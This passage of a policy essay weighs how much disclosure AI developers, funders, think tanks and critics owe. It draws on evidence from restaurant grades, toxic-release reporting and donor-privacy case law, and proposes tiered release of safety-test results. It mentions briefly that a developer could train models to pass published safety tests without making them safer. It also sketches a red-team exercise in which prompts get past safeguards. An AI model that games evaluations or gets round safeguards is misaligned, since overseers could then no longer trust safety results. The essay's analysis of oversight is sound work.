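4. Therefore, they should disclose their own.

This argument can look like just an accusation of hypocrisy. A doctor who smokes is still right to tell her patients to stop, and a company can't avoid a question about its models by pointing out that the person asking has secret donors. A think tank's situation also isn't very similar to a developer's, because a think tank can't release a dangerous model.

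Both points are correct, but they limit the argument without refuting it. Parity concerns what the critic owes, so it doesn't excuse the company, and it applies only where the two are alike. Both have people who pay for their work, staff with personal ties, and published claims that may be wrong, but only the company has model weights to protect and test results to report.

Accepting parity is also useful to the critics, because a published list of donors and sums would answer most of an accusation like Bass's.

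Parity alone would be a poor basis for accountability because it applies only to those who make demands of others. A developer that opposed every transparency law would owe the public less accountability than Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and a wealthy funder could avoid it by never commenting on others' secrecy.

### Who owes what

| Argument | Frontier developer | Billion-dollar funder | Ten-person think tank | Lone blogger |
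|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed risk | Reasons before a release, and a body that hears objections | Reasons for any grant that speeds up AI | Little, since lawmakers decide whether to adopt its ideas | Nothing, unless a post could help someone cause grave harm |
| Claims that outsiders can't check | Access for outside evaluators | An outside check on how it handles conflicts of interest | The data and calculations behind its estimates | Sources, and any financial stake |
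| Missed mistakes | Published safety evidence and paid critics | Grants to capable people who disagree with it | An outside reviewer for major reports | Prompt corrections |
| Parity | Whatever it asks of rivals and governments | Its AI holdings, if its grantees ask about other people's | Its donors, if it asks who funds others | Their own shares, if they ask about other people's |

The argument that public accountability helps catch missed mistakes may apply most strongly to funders. Coefficient Giving funds so much AI safety work that many of the people who might notice its mistakes are its own grantees.

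### Duties in proportion to power

The duties in the table shrink from left to right because an organisation's duties should grow with its power, which is also roughly what Reich concludes about large philanthropic gifts. Exposing people to risk is worse the more harm an organisation can do without anyone else's agreement. An unverifiable claim matters more when more people have to rely on it, and an uncorrected mistake does more damage when it spreads further. All of these depend on how much an organisation can change what happens to other people, which is a reasonable definition of power. Parity allows duties to differ because it requires equal treatment only in similar situations.

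Compliance costs are another reason to scale the rules to an organisation's size. One full-time compliance officer would be 10% of a ten-person think tank's staff but only 0.02% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees, so uniform rules would mostly silence small groups.

No single number measures power over AI, but four questions would cover most of it:

- **What is the worst thing the organisation could do without anyone's permission?** For developers, computing power is a rough guide, and tests of what their models can do are a better one.
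- **How much does it spend each year on influencing AI?** The total should include every affiliate.
- **How much do others depend on it?** One measure is the percentage of its grantees' budgets that it provides.
- **How much does it influence the law?** Evidence includes election spending, bills it drafted, and staff it pays for in government offices.

An organisation's duties should depend on its highest score rather than its average. Leading the Future would have a low average because it trains no models and no research group relies on it, but its election spending gives it a lot of power. Likewise, a blogger who posted instructions for making a pathogen would score very highly on the first question, and the blogger's duties should reflect that score.

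Wherever the thresholds are, some organisations will try to stay below them. The US government makes large industrial sites report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) finds that companies reduced emission rates at the power plants that had to report, but increased them by 25 to 60% at their plants below the threshold. A donor could do something similar by moving grants from a private foundation to a limited liability company. Counting affiliates together would prevent the simplest versions of this, and spreading the requirements across several thresholds, instead of imposing them all at one, would give organisations less reason to stay below each.

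### Restaurant hygiene grades

These arguments lose much of their practical value if publicity doesn't change what organisations do. Organisations might still owe people reasons for a risk, but giving those reasons wouldn't make anyone safer. Most of the evidence on whether publicity changes behaviour comes from other industries, most famously restaurants.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows, after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results so easily. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They reported that:

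- inspection scores rose by about 5%;
- restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, although hygiene had made no difference to revenue before;
- hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the fall in illness.

That fall probably had little to do with the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. They found that Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to contaminated eggs. Cases were already falling before grading began. In 1998 they fell by 20% in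 Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California and found about the same estimated effect, even though no county there had changed its grading.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion because illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. But they also found no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, then questioned whether one county's grades could have cut illness by 20% across the region so quickly. That seems unlikely, and the outbreak is a much simpler explanation.

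Jin and Leslie also used the fall in illness in the hospital figures to argue that scores had risen because kitchens got cleaner, rather than because inspectors became more lenient. Without that evidence, leniency is again a serious possibility. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so customers probably did respond to the grades, but it is less clear that their food became safer.

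The figures from New York City are more encouraging: after the city introduced restaurant grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the five years before, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But this also compares one place with its surroundings, so it could have the same weakness as the Los Angeles study.

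### Toxic-release reporting

Factories are a closer comparison to AI companies, because both can harm people who never buy anything from them. After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made American manufacturers publish how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical every factory released, but didn't require them to release less.

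Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). They fell by an average of 7% a year until 1993, but by only 2% a year for the next five years. Disclosure doesn't explain all of this fall. For example, releases into the air fell most steadily, and a 1990 law had put new limits on them. Manufacturers' total toxic waste, including what they recycled or treated, rose by 5% between 1991 and 1999, although manufacturing output grew by 48%.

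Comparing companies gives better evidence. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) summarises a study of 40 firms whose share prices reacted most strongly to the first reports. These firms cut their releases by an average of 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, while others in the same industries cut theirs by 0.17 pounds. The 40 firms also cut more than the 40 largest polluters, so the result isn't simply due to the dirtiest firms having the most to cut.

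However, some firms reduced their figures by changing how they estimated releases, or by switching to chemicals that weren't on the list and could be more toxic. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp's *Information Disclosure Policy* found that when state governments publicised the data, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to people's health hardly changed. An AI developer could similarly train its models to pass the safety tests whose results it has to publish, without making the models much safer.

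Tomar (2023) found that American facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after the government published their data, whereas measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. The companies compared themselves with their peers and appeared to worry about future laws, which may explain why they responded. Both motives should be strong in AI, where a few rivals watch each other closely and legislators are already writing bills.

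### When disclosure works

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems, finding three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Their highly effective rating for restaurant grades relied on Jin and Leslie's results and now looks too generous. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

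Their explanation is that disclosure has to work through a chain of events. People must receive new information, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation must then notice the change and respond in a way that helps to achieve the policy's aim. The policy fails if any link fails. Hospital report cards failed at several links, because few patients knew about them and patients in an emergency can't shop around. Report cards for heart surgeons may even have led some to avoid the sickest patients.

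AI disclosure meets some of the conditions for this chain to work:

| Condition | Does AI disclosure meet it? |
|---|---|
| People want the information | Yes, at least regulators, journalists, investors and business customers |
| It arrives when they can use it | Partly: safety reports appear with the model, too late to object to its release, and charities' tax returns appear much later |
| They can understand and compare it | Mostly no: reports are long and technical, and companies use different risk scales |
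| They can act on it | Partly: customers can switch to another model, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe |
| The organisation notices and cares | Usually yes for companies with customers and investors, less so for a funder with one rich donor |
| Its response reduces the real risk | Unknown |

Comparing organisations is the biggest problem, since even the Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't measure safety. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to consider other tools when there are no agreed measures, when risks are hard to communicate, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. The first two conditions clearly apply to loss-of-control risk, and the third may apply to many state agencies. This is a good argument for combining disclosure with minimum safety standards.

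Mortgage lending is probably a better model for AI than restaurants. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, and the data now include borrowers' race and income. Few home buyers read them, but campaign groups used them to find banks that seemed to discriminate, and regulators could consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve a merger. Lending to black borrowers grew by 94% between 1993 and 2000, although a strong economy and other policies also contributed. AI disclosure can work the same way. Hardly anyone will read a system card before using a chatbot, but the Midas Project compared OpenAI's system cards with the company's promises, and an attorney general can act on a complaint based on that kind of comparison.

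### What the public wants

Americans strongly support outside oversight of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An earlier Quinnipiac survey, covered in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, found 76% thought businesses weren't transparent enough about AI.

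Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Overall, 66% of Americans want more and 12% want less. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* has a similar result, with 65% saying that the government has done too little.

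These polls support one premise of the imposed-risk argument, since it is hard to claim that the public has tacitly consented to the current arrangements when 86% want different ones. They can't show that high accountability is right, because majorities are sometimes wrong and people can tell a pollster they support safety standards without giving anything up. The answers also concern companies and governments, so they are little evidence of how much people want to know about think tanks and funders.

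People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters in an early 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that an October poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the group Navigator's respondents trusted most to regulate AI. Many of those experts work at the evaluators and research groups described earlier, so the public would have good reason to ask who funds them.

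## Arguments for limits on disclosure and scrutiny

An evaluator that names its funders may lose donors who want to stay anonymous, and one that publishes everything it learns about a model may help somebody build a weapon. Some people oppose disclosure only because they have something to hide, but there are five serious arguments for limiting it.

### Information hazards

1. Some true information helps people to cause serious harm.
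2. Developers and evaluators hold information of this kind.
3. Publication can't be undone, and it reaches people who would misuse the information.
4. Therefore, developers and evaluators should keep some of what they know from the public.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details. For example, a well-prepared physicist who hears the idea of a fission bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even if the information is already public, because attackers have many options and anyone who points out the most promising ones saves them a long search.

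Attention hazards are a particular problem for evaluators. If evaluators report that a model is unusually good at planning one type of attack, attackers can learn where to start, even if the report contains no instructions.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom added a danger specific to AI. If the leading developer shares its methods, its rivals catch up, and it can no longer pause for safety work without falling behind. In a simple model from the paper, building an advanced AI takes a certain number of key ideas, and a lab succeeds only if it finds all of them. Suppose there are ten ideas and a small lab has a 40% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding all ten is about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰). If the leader publishes five of the ideas, the small lab's chance rises to about 1%, roughly a hundred times higher. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be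 realistic, but it shows why even partial openness about methods could change who is in the race.

He doesn't conclude that developers should be secretive in general. He judges each kind of openness separately:

- Sharing code and scientific methods probably does little harm while advanced AI is far off, but could make the race more dangerous when it is close.
- Openness about what models can do has mixed effects, because it helps society to prepare but may also intensify the race.
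- Openness about safety techniques is good, provided that it doesn't give away too much else.
- Openness about goals, plans and governance is generally welcome, partly because developers who trust each other have less reason to rush.

Most of what critics want AI organisations to disclose, such as donors, conflicts of interest and who can stop a release, belongs in the last group or has nothing to do with the technology. A list of METR's donors, for example, would not help anyone make a pathogen.

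Even where a hazard is real, secrecy has drawbacks. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about a model's safety more easily than about its abilities, because feedback on abilities is more objective. Safety work therefore probably gains more from outside criticism than work on abilities does. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, and turned it into a bestseller.

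The biggest problem with limiting disclosure is that the people who decide what is hazardous often benefit from secrecy. Bostrom himself warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment were meant to avoid helping other developers. They could slow a dangerous race, but they also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, so somebody other than the company should check such redactions. SB 53 doesn't routinely require such checks.

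### Privacy of association

1. Most people can influence politics only by joining or funding a group.
2. Some of them will stop if their names become known, because they fear reprisals.
3. Unpopular groups will lose the most support.
4. Therefore, governments shouldn't force groups to reveal their supporters without a very good reason.

The best example for this argument comes from Alabama, where in 1956 the attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, from the state. A court ordered the group to hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP produced most of its other records and was willing to name its officers, but it refused to name ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

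In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the NAACP didn't have to give the state its membership list. Members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama said it needed the list to establish whether the NAACP was doing business there without registering, but the court held that this didn't justify the danger to members.

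*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to information that only a regulator would see. California had required charities to give its attorney general a copy of the federal form that names their largest donors. The state said the forms helped it catch fraud and promised to keep them confidential. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three for all charities, not just those whose donors could show they faced reprisals. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The majority thought the state should have seriously considered asking for names only when it was investigating a particular charity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that many donors don't mind publicity and that the court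 should have required evidence of a real burden.

These judgments allow a lot of disclosure. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that make groups disclose who funds certain election advertisements, because voters have a strong interest in knowing. A law that made every AI think tank publish its donors would be harder to defend in court. But the First Amendment restricts governments, so a think tank can still choose to publish its donors, and a newspaper can refuse to quote one that won't.

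The moral argument for donor anonymity depends on who the donor is. An OpenAI engineer who gives $500 to a group that wants to stop the company from training new models could reasonably fear for her job, and her gift gives her hardly any power over the group. A billionaire who gives $5 million can't be sacked, and the group might change its plans to keep him happy. A high threshold for naming donors, such as $10,000, would protect the engineer and reveal the billionaire. Large donors who face serious threats could apply for an exemption. The Supreme Court created one in 1982 for the Socialist Workers Party in Ohio, whose supporters had been harassed, although ordinary parties still had to name their contributors.

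### Compelled speech

1. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent.
2. A law that makes a company publish its views on a controversial subject takes away that freedom.
3. The risks of AI are a controversial subject.
4. Therefore, a government needs a very strong reason to make AI companies publish their views on those risks.

Since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, American courts have usually let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services. Opinions get much stronger protection, and technology companies have used this distinction to challenge several California laws.

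In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced X to give its opinion on contested political questions. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

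A month before its ruling on X, the same court kept another California requirement on hold in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a case brought by a trade association. Online businesses would have had to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and report the results to the state. The reports would have been confidential, but the court thought requiring them was still probably unconstitutional.

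xAI has been less successful so far. At the end of 2025, it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

SB 53 has something in common with all three laws. A developer must describe how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and one that doesn't believe such risks are real would still have to discuss them in terms the state chose. This requirement resembles AB 587. But most of SB 53 concerns what a company does and what its tests found, which are facts about a product. The company can also still say it thinks the danger is negligible.

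Legislatures can avoid most of the problem by asking for facts: which tests the company ran, when, what the results were and who could have stopped the release. They can also let inspectors test the model, which requires the company to provide access but not to express an opinion. If courts become hostile to written risk reports, the case for outside evaluators gets stronger.

### Evasive and defensive communication

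1. People write more cautiously when anyone might read what they write.
2. Cautious documents tell readers less.
3. Therefore, a rule that makes organisations publish more can leave the public knowing less.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency doesn't prevent deception. This was her explanation for why British institutions had become more open without becoming more trusted. People who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". For example, an employer who expects an applicant to read a reference writes something bland, and the next employer learns nothing from it.

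In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated publicly that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of the company's research. This was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a speedup well below the private estimate.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began with a strong commitment to openness. In a September 2016 blog post, *Update on How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing*, it explained why it would publish less detail about its grants. It said that writing up a grant for strangers took a lot of staff time, and that frank comments about people and organisations could damage relationships with them. It also said that the most useful criticism tended to come from people who already knew the subject well, and staff could talk to them privately.

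Those are sensible reasons for a funder to write shorter grant pages, but they don't show that private criticism is enough. The funder picks the people it consults, and in AI safety many of the best-informed people depend on its grants. The funder could pay a few critics who have never received its money to read a sample of its internal grant files, and let them publish their conclusions without quoting the files.

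O'Neill still wanted institutions to be held to account. She argued for what she called intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge an institution's work. She also thought organisations should communicate in ways that let others check what they say, which is more demanding than posting documents on a website. Her argument applies much less to numbers than to prose, because it is harder to be evasive when reporting a $2 million donation than when describing a company's safety culture.

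### Costs to small organisations

Complying with uniform disclosure rules takes a much larger share of a small group's budget than of a large one's. If the cost is high enough, small groups close or stop commenting on public affairs, leaving only organisations with legal departments.

The administrative burden on small organisations is a good reason to scale disclosure rules to size, as American tax law already does, but not to abandon them. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less files only a brief electronic notice, and one with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can use a shortened return. Some disclosures also take almost no work. An American charity that has to report its large donors to the IRS already has the list, so publishing it would take an hour or so. The charity might lose some of those donors, but that is an objection about privacy, separate from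 the administrative burden.

Legal demands are much harder to scale, because the sender decides how large they are.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Encode, an AI policy non-profit that worked on SB 53, had three full-time employees in August 2025. One was its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. He and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

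OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests for documents. They are transcribed in *OpenAI #15* by thezvi, the name under which Mowshowitz blogs, with commentary very hostile to OpenAI. Six of the requests concerned possible links with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went further:

- documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates;
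- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53, which was still before the legislature.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, got a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma, and so did his organisation. It covered his funding and everything he had about OpenAI's governance and investors, but didn't mention SB 53. Johnston said complying would have meant giving OpenAI what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring.

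Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He said the same about the Midas Project, which had campaigned against the restructuring. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said lawyers usually begin with broad requests and negotiate them down. He added that the deputy was working for a firm that delivers legal papers and had called Calvin beforehand. Another OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

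Both groups denied receiving any money from Musk. Johnston pointed out that he himself had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", as Futurism reported. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing.

OpenAI's question about who funds Encode and the Midas Project was fair. Both groups want AI companies to be more open, so by the parity argument they should be willing to disclose their own funders. Kwon is also right that lawyers draft subpoenas broadly. A year later, a subpoena to OpenAI from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "identifying" a meeting as giving its time, place, medium and all participants.

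Answering a question about Musk's money doesn't require every document about a state bill. OpenAI was asking for a lot even about Musk himself. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ruled at the end of August 2025 that OpenAI would have to wait for further evidence about his $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any role Meta had played in it. The Encode subpoena had covered both topics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company risked becoming a frightening power.

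The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but the subpoenas could still have that effect. A large company can afford to negotiate over a broad request for months, while a group of three has to find a lawyer before it can refuse. Johnston later said insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the dispute.

An organisation's political opponent is a poor choice to receive its disclosures. OpenAI could have asked both groups for a signed statement about Musk's funding, and gone to the judge if the answer looked false. Judges can also limit what outsiders to a lawsuit must produce and make the party requesting it pay the cost. Advocacy groups can publish the names of their large donors in advance, which would give a company much less of an excuse to demand their emails.

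### When the government is the one asking

Governments can also misuse scrutiny, and they have more power than OpenAI. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences it listed include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

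A risk warning is weak evidence by itself. Companies have good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, and they routinely warn that policy changes could hurt their business, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out.

Anthropic's recent history is better evidence. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label,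 and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The export control that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June came during this dispute. While the company's technical staff were in Washington arguing against it, the Department of War announced on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The control may still have been justified on security grounds, but the public couldn't check because the government hadn't published the rules it was applying.

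### Who sees the information, and when

Four of the five arguments support limits on who receives information or when, but not withholding it from everyone. An information hazard is a reason to keep a dangerous prompt off the internet, but not to hide it from an expert who could help fix the model. The NAACP offered its officers' names but withheld those of its members, and the *Bonta* majority objected to California collecting donors' names before it had any reason to investigate. O'Neill wanted scrutiny by competent people with enough time to judge. Small groups can keep records and produce them when someone has a good reason to ask.

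Unlike the other arguments, the compelled-speech argument can apply even when only a regulator reads the disclosure. But it mostly limits what a government can make a company write, and leaves the government more room to inspect the company or require it to disclose plain facts.

The natural answer is tiered disclosure, which gives different people different parts of the same information. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help amateurs make a biological weapon. It asks 60 volunteers with no training in biology to each write a plan for producing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. Half can use the model without its safeguards, and the others only a search engine. Experts judge that 18 of the 30 plans written with the model would work, compared with 6 of the other 30. The developer then switches on the safeguards, and its testers find 12 prompts that get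 past them. Engineers fix nine of these weaknesses by the planned launch date.

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public, at release | The type of test, the size of each group and both success rates; who ran and paid for the test; who approved the release, and whether the evaluator objected |
| The regulator, before release | Results for each stage of the plans, a description of the three unfixed weaknesses, the schedule for fixing them, and any objections from staff |
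| A vetted evaluator, on secure computers | The task, the volunteers' plans, all 12 prompts, and the model with and without safeguards |
| The public, six months after the last fix | How many prompts got past the safeguards and roughly how they worked, the regulator's assessment, and the developer's reasons for launching when it did |

The first row is already detailed enough for useful criticism. A statistician could calculate from it that the model raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. The model almost certainly helped, but with so few volunteers the true effect could be anywhere from about 17 to 63 points. Nobody outside could have worked this out if the developer had written only that the model gave "some assistance".

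Publishing the success rates creates an attention hazard, because would-be attackers learn that the model is useful to them. The developer can reduce the hazard by leaving out which pathogen the task imitated and which stage of the plan the model helped with most. The working plans should never become public, and the evaluator doesn't need to keep copies.

The delay in the last row comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to protect its users and a reason not to ignore the problem.

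### Where the split fails

Tiered disclosure depends on the people in the middle tiers doing their jobs. A secretive regulator can read the developer's results, do nothing, and leave the public believing that the developer is being properly overseen. To make this harder, the law could require the regulator to publish when it received the results, whether it asked for changes, and whether the developer made them. None of this information would help an attacker. The evaluator should also be free to state publicly whether the developer's summary is a fair account of the full results, even if it can't explain why.

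A partisan regulator could use test results to block one company's model while approving a similar model from a company it favours. A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to run fewer tests, or to describe the results as vaguely as the law allows. Published thresholds that apply to every company would make favouritism easier to spot, and written reasons for each decision would give a court something to review. But courts are slow. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's label eight months after the dispute began, longer than some models stay on the market.

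A developer could send the results to two regulators that answer to different politicians, for example in California and at the European Commission, so that neither could hide a serious finding without the other knowing. But information can leak from every extra recipient, and California's accident with the donor forms shows that officials can accidentally publish what they promised to protect. The most dangerous material should therefore stay on the evaluator's secure computers, where officials can inspect it without taking copies.

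The evaluator can also fail, especially if the developer chose it. Having a public body assign evaluators solves that problem only if the body is independent of the government of the day, because a partisan body might choose its allies.

A delay in disclosure can become permanent secrecy, as it can under SB 53, whose exemption from the public records law has no end date. A better rule would set a release date when the developer files the document and require the developer to justify any extension to someone who has read it.
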